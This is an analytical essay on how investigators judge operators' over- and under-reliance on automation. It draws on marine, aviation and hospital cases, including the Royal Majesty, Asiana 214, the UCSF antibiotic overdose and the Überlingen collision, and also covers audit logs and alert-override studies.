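The thirty plots are not independent evidence, because one bad habit could have produced every missed comparison. The navigator trained new officers on the equipment, and the second officer had learned the routine from him and the chief officer a few weeks earlier. The plots still support the case that the crew over-relied on the GPS, but the shared training weakens any claim that one of them was more careless than the others. The board accordingly also named the company's training, the equipment's design and the operating procedures in its probable cause. It singled out only the second officer, for failing to act on the cues of the final evening.

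Investigators must also consider how well anyone could have monitored such a system. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation* revisits a 1983 paper of the same name by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She argued that people watch a display less effectively after about half an hour, and that someone told to supervise a machine because it outperforms human judgement has been given "an impossible task". Her argument partly excuses an officer who overlooked two small abbreviations late in an uneventful voyage. It is less of an excuse for not using the Loran-C, because a comparison once an hour does not require continuous vigilance.

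The board tried to rule out other reasons for inattention. It excluded fatigue based on the officers' own accounts of their sleep, but could not exclude alcohol because the contractor did not take samples until 25 to 28 hours after the grounding. Investigators had seen no sign that anyone had been drinking, however, and one officer's condition on the last night could not explain what his colleagues had failed to do the day before.

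### Asiana 214

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three passengers died and 49 other people were seriously injured, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). The relevant events took place during one landing approach, whereas the evidence from the Royal Majesty covers a day and a half.

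The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. In the NTSB's account, he selected an autopilot mode that instead made the aircraft start to climb, because it was below the altitude set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to maintain speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

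The pilot may have been wrong about what the autothrottle was doing, and the crew may also have failed to watch the airspeed. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) quotes the NTSB's statement of probable cause, which lists these failures separately as the "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" and "inadequate monitoring of airspeed". A pilot who understood HOLD could have added power by hand, and even one who didn't could have read the airspeed and seen it falling.

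The belief and the monitoring also require different evidence. For the belief, investigators looked at what the pilot said and what he had been taught. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing* reports that he said he thought the autothrottle was "always working". Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training made this belief easier to hold, and the board listed their inadequate description of the system as a contributing factor. For the monitoring, investigators looked at what the airspeed display showed, when anyone reacted to it, and which callouts the crew made. Wings Magazine reports that the pilots did not follow company procedures for calling out altitude, speed and their own actions. A cockpit voice recorder can capture such callouts, so their absence from a recording is better evidence than the absence of written Loran-C readings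 on the ship.

According to GBH's *NTSB too much technology too little training caused Asiana crash* (2014), Asiana conceded that the crew had failed to monitor and maintain airspeed, but argued that they reasonably believed the automatic throttle would keep the aircraft fast enough. The argument has some force, since people do watch a quantity less closely when they think a machine is controlling it. But whether a check is worth making depends on the effort it takes and the loss it could prevent. Reading the airspeed takes a glance and could prevent the loss of the aircraft, so it is worth doing even with a very reliable autothrottle.

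The evidence for over-reliance is weaker here than on the Royal Majesty. Three pilots missed the same mode change, but they did so during a single busy period, and the board thought fatigue had probably degraded their performance. They may have missed this one small indication as much because of the display or their training as because they trusted the machine. According to Wings Magazine, investigators also counted 20 to 30 errors during the approach. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors the same method would find in an uneventful landing.

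### Interviewing the crew

Interviewers generally let the operator describe what happened, in their own order and without interruption, before showing them any flight data or transcript. They then produce the records and ask about the differences. An operator who has seen the speed trace first can no longer separate what they knew at the time from what they have just learned. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. In a 1974 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people who had watched films of car crashes gave higher estimates of speed when asked how fast the cars "smashed" into each other than when asked how fast they "hit".

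People also tend to fill gaps in memory with what they usually do. The Royal Majesty's chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months as a watch officer on the ship. He reported a one-mile difference between the receivers, which was ordinary for waters near Bermuda but impossible given the ship's real position that afternoon. We can't tell from his testimony whether he was protecting himself or honestly remembering other voyages.

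Because witnesses may fear legal or professional consequences, a statement that harms the speaker is more credible than one that helps him. The claim to have checked the Loran-C helped the officers who made it. The second officer's admission that he had misled the master could only harm him, so it deserves more weight. Testimony also depends on when other evidence emerges. Investigators learned of the fishing vessel's radio call after the public hearing, where nobody had asked the second officer whether he was listening to that channel. By then the company had dismissed him and he was no longer in the country.

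Interviews are a particularly poor way to find out that an operator had lost track of an automated system's mode. Gawron describes a 1996 review by a team from the Federal Aviation Administration, the U.S. aviation regulator, which found lack of mode awareness in only 6% of incident and accident reports. The team suspected that the true share was higher, because people find it difficult to report what they were not aware of. A pilot can report that he wrongly believed the autothrottle was working only after someone has told him that it was not.

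Gawron also lists five questions that researchers proposed in 1975 for judging the role of automation in an accident. They cover whether the pilot acquired the necessary information, evaluated it properly, understood the true state of the aircraft, chose the safest option, and carried it out. An interviewer who asks each question separately is less likely to accept "I thought it was working" as an answer to whether the pilot looked at the airspeed.

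### Re-enacting the accident

Investigators can begin a re-enactment by testing the equipment. When technicians tested the Royal Majesty's GPS with the antenna disconnected, it sent dead-reckoning positions to the autopilot, as the board had suspected. Such a test can establish what a display would have shown, but not whether anyone read it.

To find out whether a cue was noticeable, investigators can put comparable crews in a simulator with the same displays, workload and sequence of events. If most of them miss the cue, it is hard to blame the original crew for missing it too. If they all notice it, the finding is weaker than it may seem, because ten successful crews out of ten are still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four (with 95% confidence).

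Simulator crews also know they are being tested and expect something to go wrong. For the Royal Majesty, the hardest condition to reproduce would be the day of uneventful sailing before the lights appeared. Strauch reports that an experiment by Wickens and Kessel found that people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automated one. A simulator crew that steers the ship or flies the aircraft itself may therefore perform better than a crew that was only supervising. Even a faithful simulation measures what other people do in that situation and cannot show what the original crew noticed.

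### When there is almost no recording

Investigators sometimes have to explain a decision without recorded data or testimony from the person who made it. On 14 June 2003 the charter fishing boat Taki-Tooo capsized while crossing the bar at Tillamook Bay, Oregon, a shallow stretch where ocean waves can become very steep. The captain and ten of the 17 passengers died. The captain had no automation to rely on, but the NTSB still had to infer what he had known and why he acted as he did.

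Investigators used other sources to work out what the captain knew. His widow said he had checked marine forecasts the night before and again that morning. Survivors and weather records helped establish the conditions. He had waited at the bar for about half an hour and had seen other boats cross. One was a boat he used to operate, which was as long as the Taki-Tooo and had a slightly less powerful engine. He tried to cross a few minutes after that boat got through.

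This is good evidence that he was attentive to the danger. To explain why he went ahead, investigators drew on research finding that experienced people under pressure tend to compare a situation with ones they have handled before, and often persist with a plan as conditions worsen. His 26 years of operating charter boats in the area, the successful crossings and the passengers waiting on board all fit that account. The investigators found no evidence that fatigue, illness or money explained his decision.

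This approach can explain a decision that the record alone does not. After an airliner crashed near Huntington, West Virginia, in 1970, investigators had the pilots' recorded conversation but could not determine why they had descended too low. However, a researcher who knows the outcome can nearly always find some influence that fits it. The Taki-Tooo report was rightly cautious, saying only that the captain's experience, his passengers and the other boats "probably" influenced him. Nobody could ask him which of these mattered, or whether he would have stayed in harbour without them.

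## How do hospitals reconstruct an error made with computer support?

When a hospital reviews a medication error, the people who made the decisions can usually describe what they were thinking, and the computer system has a time-stamped record of much of what they did on screen. The Taki-Tooo investigators had neither. But a ward has nothing like a cockpit voice recorder, so a doubt that a nurse mentions to a colleague, or keeps to herself, goes unrecorded. Reviewers have to combine interviews with computer records, and their choice of method affects what they look for in both.

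### What the review methods cover

Root cause analysis is the most familiar method. A small team builds a timeline and asks why each step happened until it reaches a cause that the hospital can change. Many teams stopped at a person's mistake and recommended retraining. In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation, an American charity, published a revision called RCA2, short for "root cause analysis and actions". Teams using RCA2 may not treat a human error or a broken rule as a root cause and must find out what led to it. They also rank remedies by strength, from weak ones such as training, warnings and double checks to strong ones such as a design that makes the error impossible.

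Sally Taylor-Adams and Charles Vincent published the London Protocol in 2004. Reviewers who use it identify each point where care went wrong and then list the contributing factors, from the patient's condition to staffing and management. They expect to find several causes rather than a single root cause. The Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model, from the University of Wisconsin, describes how people, tasks, tools, surroundings and organisation affect one another. NHS England draws on SEIPS in its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, introduced in 2022, under which hospitals decide what to investigate largely by how much they could learn.

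| Method | What reviewers ask about the clinician | What they ask about the software |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause analysis | Which action led to the harm, and why did the clinician take it? | Did the software malfunction or mislead? |
| RCA2 | What made this error likely for anyone doing the job? | Could a design change make the error impossible? |
| London Protocol | How did knowledge, workload and teamwork affect each decision? | Was the technology usable and suited to the task? |
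| SEIPS and the English framework | How do people normally get this work done? | How does the software fit the tasks, the ward and the organisation? |

None of these methods is meant to establish whether a clinician was careless. RCA2 teams refer crimes, deliberately unsafe acts, patient abuse and substance misuse to a separate process, and look for system causes in everything else. The English framework likewise leaves liability to other bodies. So a review that doesn't criticise a nurse does not clear her. The report may still contain the best evidence about whether her reliance on the computer was reasonable, since the workload, the screen layout and the ward's usual practice all affect how much checking the situation called for.

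### The antibiotic overdose at UCSF

In 2013 the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy who was there for a colonoscopy about 39 times the intended dose of the antibiotic Septra. Staff discovered the error only when he complained of confusion and of feeling numb all over, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Hours after taking the tablets he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

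Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, spoke to the people involved and described the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*. In *The downsides of automating health care*, the physician and blogger Skeptical Scalpel (2015) credits the hospital for publicising the error, and the staff, the patient and his mother for letting others tell their stories. Without their cooperation, the public would know little about what the people involved were thinking.

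The correct dose was one tablet, as Wachter told UCSF (2015). The review of his book by Salber (2015), in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, traces how one became 38½. A pharmacist told the resident physician to change her original order so that the dose would be 160 mg. She typed 160, meaning the whole dose. The software had kept the unit from the earlier order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and so it multiplied her figure by the boy's weight. Because one tablet supplied 160 mg, the number of tablets came out equal to his weight in kilograms, which must have been about 38.5:

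160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The Hospitalist instead attributes the overdose to one wrong number typed into a single field. If Salber's account is right, the resident typed the number she intended, but the unit was wrong. An investigator who records the cause as "typing error" rather than "unit carried over from the last order" will look for a careless doctor instead of examining how the hospital had configured the software.

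The Hospitalist reports that the software flagged the dose as too high each time, and that each time a person decided to keep it. The warnings were correct, and people were wrong to dismiss them. *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, attributes the overdose largely to colleagues who had advised the ordering physician to ignore the alerts. Her dismissal is therefore weaker evidence about her in particular, because their advice suggests that other doctors in the hospital were ignoring alerts too. The primer's account also leaves open whether she read the warning and disagreed with it, or closed it without taking in what it was about.

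In Salber's account, a robot then processed the order instead of a pharmacist. The robot only had to match the order, while a person counting out 38½ tablets for one patient would have had another chance to notice that the number was unusual.

The last check was at the bedside. The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward she did not know. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) recounts that she thought the dose seemed like a lot and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in some kind of research programme, and gave him the tablets. His mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so he had reason not to object.

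On this account, the nurse was attentive and the problem was detectable, because she noticed it. She erred by accepting the scan as an answer to her doubt. A barcode check compares the medicine in the nurse's hand with the order. It can catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but if the order itself is wrong, the scanner confirms the wrong order. She would have seen "39" whether or not the physician had meant 39, so the scan could not resolve her doubt. The officers of the Royal Majesty had the same problem when they checked the GPS against positions they had plotted from it.

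Comparing the effort of a check with its likely benefit gives a fairly clear result here. Scanning could not have caught an error in the order. Asking the head nurse or the pharmacy would have taken a few minutes, had a good chance of catching the error, and could have prevented a life-threatening overdose. Giving the tablets without asking was therefore over-reliance, a commission error that followed a wrong confirmation. How much to blame the nurse is less clear. Reviewers would need to know whether anyone had taught her what the scanner does and does not compare, and whether nurses on that ward could interrupt a busy senior colleague without trouble.

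Her account also calls for some caution. According to Wachter, in WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, she had been telling herself that the order was weird. She said this after she knew what had happened, and mild unease can seem like definite suspicion in retrospect. But she gains nothing by admitting this, which makes her account more credible.

### Dismissing the alert and trusting the scan

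Wachter said in The World that people defer to technology because they have grown used to it being right more often than they are. This fits the nurse, who accepted one output of the hospital's computer system, but not the doctors and pharmacists, who overrode its alerts in the same chain of events.

Staff may have dismissed the alert but trusted the barcode scan because of their past experience with each. Wachter told WHYY that physicians received 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts a month, and people stop reading warnings that arrive in such numbers. A barcode scanner interrupts less often, and when it does flag a problem, the nurse may be holding the wrong drug. A simpler possibility is that everyone accepted whichever output let the work continue, since heeding the alert would have meant stopping to reconsider. To choose between these explanations, reviewers would need to know how often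 each function had been right and what nurses did on other days when the scanner flagged a problem. If they routinely worked around these warnings, trust in the scanner would be a poor explanation of this case.

The size of a dose does not prove that a nurse relied on a computer. AHRQ describes a patient who died after a nurse misread a correct electronic order for 800 mg of phenytoin, an antiseizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The correct dose needed four 250 mg vials and the wrong one needed 32, yet the nurse went ahead without any computer endorsing the larger figure. In the UCSF case, the evidence of reliance is the order of events: the nurse had a doubt, scanned the tablet, and went ahead.

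An incident in PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* gives more direct evidence of how a nurse weighed a machine against another source. A pharmacy staff member had accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the ordering system in place of Dilantin, a brand of phenytoin. The nurse noticed that the display on the drug cabinet disagreed with a handwritten entry on the medication record, and trusted the display. PSQH attributes both errors to automation bias. That explanation fits the nurse's error better, since she had two conflicting sources in front of her, although preferring print is not unreasonable in itself, given the medication errors that handwriting has caused. The pharmacy error could have been a simple confusion of two similar names.

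The statistics depend on how reviewers classify such events. In an interview with AHRQ, Wachter cited a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors in which the researchers attributed 6% to technology, a figure he thought was probably too low. If a doctor ignores an alert after seeing 57 others that day, a reviewer may well record a human error, but Wachter would count it as harm from the technology. Reviewers could classify the dismissed alerts at UCSF either way.

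### What an audit log records

An audit log is a time-stamped record of what a user opened, entered, accepted or overrode in a computer system. American hospitals must keep one under the Security Rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, as *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* explains. The logs were designed to protect privacy by showing who had looked at a patient's record, not to measure attention.

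A typical log records the user's name, the workstation, the patient, the time and a code for the action. Actions include logging in and out, opening a chart, viewing a result, entering or changing an order, and signing a note. Many systems also log each alert and the user's response, sometimes with a reason picked from a list. Imaging systems separately log when someone opened a scan, and drug cabinets record each withdrawal. Reviewers have to merge these sources and correct for differences between their clocks, as marine and aviation investigators do.

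A log can record a change made by software under a person's name. In a case from AHRQ, a doctor ordered intravenous antibiotics at 8 p.m. on a Tuesday, and the system scheduled the first dose for midnight. A pharmacist who thought that was too late typed 9 p.m., but the system changed this to 9 p.m. on Wednesday without his noticing. The next morning the patient had still not received a dose. A log that kept only the saved value would show the pharmacist delaying an urgent drug by 21 hours, although he had tried to schedule it three hours earlier. Similarly, the system at UCSF would have saved an order for 160 mg/kg under the resident's name. To judge either of them, a reviewer needs to know which fields the user filled in and which the software filled in or changed.

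Time on screen is harder still to establish, because most logs record only actions and an analyst has to work out what happened between them. Suppose a doctor opens a scan report, scrolls four seconds later, does nothing for 66 seconds and then clicks "sign". If the analyst treats any gap longer than five seconds as inactivity, the doctor counts as active for four seconds. If the limit is 90 seconds, the doctor counts as active for all 70 seconds the report was open. Neither rule can distinguish a doctor who spent the 66 seconds reading closely from one who spent them talking to a nurse with the report still open.

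Analysts use different rules for what counts as active use of a record system, and they often don't say which rule they used. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review of event-log research, found 58 articles that measured active use, of which only 34 explained what counted as active or cited an article that did. Some relied on measures from the software company Epic, which uses a five-second limit. An expert who tells a court that a doctor "spent four seconds on the report" should have to state the rule and show how the figure changes under another one.

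### Comparing logs with direct observation

Researchers can check a log's accuracy by comparing its times with those recorded by an observer in the clinic. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* reports such a comparison for 101 patient visits. Observers recorded when patients checked in and when staff logged on and off in the examination room. On average, their times agreed closely with the log's. The log captured all of its time points, but the observers missed the physician's log-in or log-off in about a quarter of the visits, so their record was not a perfect reference.

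The differences varied widely between individual visits. For physicians' log-ins, the standard deviation of the differences was more than seven times the size of the mean difference. Errors in both directions cancel out over many visits, so the data are good enough for studying how efficiently clinics run. But an investigator has only the one visit that ended in harm, and a small clock error can change whether the record shows a doctor opening a result just before or just after signing.

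The comparison also tested only whether the log had the right times for visible actions such as logging in. An observer cannot see whether a physician understood a particular line of a note.

Logs can also understate what a doctor knew. A doctor who never opened a result may have heard it by telephone or read it on the screen of a colleague who was logged in.

### Timing an AI result

When an AI tool has analysed a scan, investigators want to know whether the radiologist saw its result before signing the report. To establish this, they need to know at least when the result became available, when the radiologist opened it, and when the radiologist signed.

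| Order of events in the logs | What follows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist opens the AI result, then signs | The result was available for the decision | Whether the radiologist read it, or had already reached the same view |
| Radiologist signs, then opens the AI result | That viewing did not affect the signed report | Whether the radiologist had seen the result elsewhere, such as a flag in the list of waiting scans |
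| Radiologist signs before the AI result arrives | The radiologist did not rely on that result | Whether the radiologist took the absence of a flag to mean that the scan was normal |
| AI marks appear automatically with the images | The marks were on the screen | Whether the radiologist looked at them, since seeing them took no click |

The third row matters for tools that move urgent scans to the top of the list. A radiologist who finds an unflagged scan may assume that the software has cleared it when it has not finished processing the scan. That would be an omission error, and the record would contain no AI output.

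Even a complete sequence of events is of limited use if the hospital has not kept what the AI tool displayed. Some tools overwrite a result when someone runs the analysis again, or save a marked image without recording which software version produced it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), a review for staff who perform ultrasound scans, recommends documenting when and how AI contributed to an examination. It also notes that manufacturers can update some algorithms in ways that change their performance. An investigator who runs an old scan through the current version may therefore get a different result from the one the clinician saw, and could wrongly conclude that the clinician dismissed a correct warning or invented a finding.

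Reviewers can also ask other specialists to read the scan again, but even the same clinician sometimes reads a scan differently the second time. Elnaeem describes a study in which 15 physicians assessed 900 breast lesions with and without an AI tool. Variability within individual readers was 13.6% without the tool and 10.8% with it. One expert's different reading is therefore only modest evidence that the original reading was unreasonable.

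The same review finds that no existing framework transfers responsibility for an imaging report to software. The person responsible depends on the country. In the United States the interpreting physician signs the report, while in Britain suitably qualified sonographers can sign their own. An investigator should first establish whom the rules made responsible for checking the AI output, since the person who saw it may not be the person who signed the report.

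### Notes that software wrote

The problem of clinicians signing text they did not write is older than AI. Salber describes a physician friend who used a template to countersign a trainee's note. The template added a statement, which he did not read carefully, that he had examined the patient. She had gone to surgery before he could examine her. When the case went badly, he was accused of lying in the medical record, although the problem had occurred during the operation.

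AI tools that draft notes from consultation audio can create the same difficulty. In a proposed class action filed in San Diego in late 2025, a patient of Sharp HealthCare alleges that the organisation recorded visits with such a tool without permission, and that notes falsely stated that patients had consented. If a note can contain a sentence that nobody spoke or typed, investigators cannot treat it as the clinician's account of what happened. They need the original draft, the recording if anyone kept it, and the clinician's edits. A draft signed unchanged after a few seconds is a warning sign, but the clinician may have changed nothing because the draft was correct.

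### Audit logs in malpractice suits

Lawyers for injured patients in the United States routinely ask for audit logs, because the printed medical record does not show who read what or when someone added an entry. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), a New York trial court ordered a hospital to produce its log for a plaintiff who wanted to know whether a senior physician had taken part in a patient's emergency care. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered similar disclosure for the period after an operation, because the log was relevant to the patient's care during that time. Hospitals commonly object that such requests are burdensome and that the raw data mean little without an expert to interpret them. The second objection has some merit, because interpreting the data depends heavily on the rule for counting time.

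The logs are most useful for testing a specific claim. If a surgeon testifies to having studied a scan before operating, but the log shows that no account opened it until the next day, the surgeon has to explain how that was possible. A log that shows the scan open for ten minutes before the operation supports the surgeon's claim much less strongly than the first log undermines it. Logs can also reveal changes to a record. If a doctor wrote a note about a warning only after the patient collapsed, the note is weaker evidence of what the doctor believed beforehand, even if every word of it is true.

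The hospital's own analysis is usually harder to obtain. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, a body that collects such reports in confidence, and many states protect internal peer review. The federal protection does not cover the original patient records. The rule for air accidents is similar, in that a jury may hear the investigators' facts but not their conclusions. A hospital can therefore reconstruct an error involving an AI tool in detail and never publish what it found. Many malpractice claims also settle before a court makes any findings, so the number of published AI cases is a poor measure of how many errors have occurred.

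## When is ignoring a correct warning the operator's failure?

The UCSF staff who overrode correct dose warnings made the opposite error from the nurse who trusted a barcode scan. When a warning appears, operators can't tell whether it is correct, though heeding it can look like the only reasonable choice once it has proved correct. Dismissing a correct warning is under-reliance only if the operators had sufficient reason to act on it, which depends largely on how useful such warnings had been before and what else the operators knew.

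### Why people stop responding

Designers of safety alarms usually set the threshold low, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how these alarms go off at the slightest deviation from normal, most are false, and people who have experienced many false alarms respond more slowly and less often. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" phenomenon.

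The evidence for alarm fatigue is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with collision warnings that were prone to false alarms, and others in which compliance hardly changed with the false-alarm rate. In the paper's own experiment, participants ignored both high- and low-reliability warnings. A high false-alarm rate therefore makes alarm fatigue a plausible explanation for an operator's failure to respond, but an investigator still needs evidence that it was the cause in that case.

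Some operators go further and disable the alarm. Three fishermen drowned off Scotland in April 2016 when their boat, the Louisa, flooded. According to *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors*, the crew had deactivated the flooding alarm because false alarms kept waking them. Disabling an alarm is harder to defend than ignoring it once, because it also silences every later warning. Investigators would still want to know whether the crew could have had the alarm repaired and who else knew it was faulty.

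A warning can also be correct but add no new information. A doctor who renews two drugs that a patient has safely taken together for years may get a warning that the drugs interact. If the doctor already knows about the interaction and has allowed for it, overriding the warning is not under-reliance. The harm comes later, if the doctor gets used to dismissing such warnings and dismisses one that does contain new information.

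### How often a good warning is right

Suppose a warning appears in 95% of the cases where a condition is present (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95% of the cases where the condition is absent (its specificity). The condition is present in 1% of cases. In 10,000 cases, the numbers work out as follows:

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 95 | 495 | 590 |
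| No warning | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 warnings, or about 16%, are right. The other 495 are false because the condition is rare, and 5% of the 9,900 healthy cases is far more than 95% of the 100 cases with the condition.

An operator who says that these warnings are usually false is therefore correct, and isn't careless for believing it, but that doesn't justify ignoring them. A case with a warning is about 300 times as likely to have the condition as a case without one (16% against 0.05%). The operator has to check about six warnings to find one true case, which takes half an hour if each check takes five minutes. When a missed case could kill someone, finding it is worth that time, so under the expected-value test for checking, an operator who has time should make the checks.

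Operators have a better excuse for ignoring a correct warning when there are more warnings than anyone could check. At five minutes each, the 590 warnings would take 49 hours. If an employer expects one person to handle all 10,000 cases in a week, that person will have to skip most of the checks, and the employer has in effect decided that some true warnings will go unread. The problem is worse for rarer conditions. If the condition is present in one case in 10,000, about one in 527 warnings from the same system is correct, and finding each true case takes 44 hours of checking.

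Checking a warning is also different from obeying it. If a drug warning is right 16% of the time, withholding the drug whenever the warning appears could harm more patients than it helps, but looking at the chart first is clearly worthwhile. An inquiry should therefore distinguish an operator who closed the warning unread from one who investigated it and disagreed. The crew of an aircraft on a collision course may have no time to investigate. In that case they should obey even a warning that is usually false, because an unnecessary climb does very little harm compared with a collision.

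### What studies of clinical overrides found

In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found that average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital and found that they overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

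These rates show that overriding is normal, but not whether the overrides were right. In many of the studies, pharmacists, doctors or nurses checked this by reviewing patients' charts and comparing the overrides with criteria drawn from guidelines and published data. The table gives the ranges that Poly and colleagues report.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
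| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The lower limit for kidney alerts should probably be 12%, since the review lists a study with that figure. In every study that judged overrides of allergy alerts, reviewers found most of them appropriate, so a doctor who dismissed an allergy alert has a stronger defence than one who dismissed a kidney alert.

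The share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate varies so widely between studies that doctors' behaviour can hardly explain it. In two intensive-care studies conducted during overlapping months of 2016, reviewers judged none of these overrides appropriate in one and 82% appropriate in the other. The studies probably differed in which alerts they covered or in what their reviewers counted as appropriate. Reviewers within each study agreed closely (kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this only shows that they applied the same criteria consistently. An expert who cites one of these percentages against a doctor should have to explain the criteria used to calculate it.

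Doctors who override many alerts are not necessarily wrong to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices, from a system whose designers had already filtered out many unimportant warnings. Doctors and other prescribers still overrode 60% of the alerts. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of these overrides appropriate. But more than a quarter of the inappropriate ones exposed patients to a risk of sharp falls in blood pressure.

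Outpatient alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys gave the opposite result. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts and suggests that a growing number of alerts may have caused fatigue. Poly and colleagues report that 29.4% of the overrides in this study were appropriate. A doctor who overrode these alerts as the others did would therefore usually have been wrong by the reviewers' criteria.

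A reviewer's judgment that ignoring an alert was "inappropriate" is close to a finding of under-reliance, because it is based on what was in the chart rather than on whether the patient was harmed. But the reviewer had time to read the chart and only one alert to consider, while the prescriber may have had a dozen alerts and only a minute.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both Boeing pilots died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal air accident investigation agency, the BFU, draws on cockpit, radio and radar recordings and a memory chip from the Tupolev's collision-avoidance computer.

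Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders. It first announces traffic and then, if the danger persists, issues a command to climb or descend. The computers in the two aircraft coordinate these commands, so when one crew gets "climb", the other gets "descend".

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:18 | The Tupolev crew notice the Boeing on their TCAS display, about 27 nautical miles away |
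| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller starts instructing the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the climb command, and the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
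| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the captain acknowledges it |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear them |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to increase its climb, and the copilot points this out too |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

When TCAS issued its command, the crew were already carrying out a conflicting instruction from the controller, whom they trusted. The BFU assumes that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The usual explanations for an ignored warning, inattention and distrust caused by false alarms, don't fit. The crew had been discussing the other aircraft for more than a minute, and the copilot repeated the TCAS command aloud, so they were attentive and at least one of them had taken it in. False alarms had not reduced their trust,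 because according to the airline the pilots had never experienced a TCAS event.

The crew could not tell by looking outside whether to follow TCAS or the controller. They had seen the Boeing's lights, but on a dark night, with the aircraft closing at about 365 metres per second, nobody could judge its height until the last few seconds. TCAS was the better source, since the controller's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds and he didn't know what TCAS had told either crew. Most importantly, a TCAS command to climb meant that the other crew was very probably being told to descend. A captain who understood this would have known that descending was the most dangerous choice.

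Whether the captain had been given sufficient reason to put TCAS first is less clear, because the documents pointed both ways.

| Document | Passages that favoured the controller or the pilot's own judgement | Passages that favoured TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO's operating procedures | Pilots keep their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict | Pilots who deviate from a controller's instruction to follow TCAS must report it |
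| ICAO's technical standards (Annex 10) | None | Pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to a command |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a "backup" to air traffic control | Pilots must follow a command that conflicts with a controller's clearance, unless they invoke emergency authority |
| Tupolev operations manual | Looking out and following controllers' instructions are the most important means of avoiding collisions | Manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS command are prohibited |

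The prohibition in the last row is the strongest evidence of under-reliance. The same manual described climbing on command as a recommendation and left the final decision to the captain, so he could argue that he was free not to climb, but that did not make him free to descend. In his favour, the aircraft was already starting down when the command came, so obeying the prohibition meant reversing a manoeuvre that a controller had just urgently requested. The manual did not cover that situation.

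Training had not prepared the crew for it either. They had taken a theory course, passed a test and practised in a parked aircraft, but the airline had no simulator with TCAS. The BFU considered this a disadvantage, because simulator training teaches crews to choose the correct response under stress as well as to fly it. The Boeing's pilots had trained in a simulator, and the captain began his descent within about two seconds. But their exercises had not included a conflict with a controller, and they received no conflicting instruction that night, so their response does not show that they would have done better in the Tupolev.

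The Tupolev's copilot is a closer comparison. He had the same type of TCAS training as the captain and apparently recognised that the command mattered, so the training had not made the right response impossible to see. But he sat behind the pilots with no assigned duties, while the captain was handling the radio, supervising the pilot who was flying and searching the wrong part of the sky after the controller wrongly said the Boeing was on their right.

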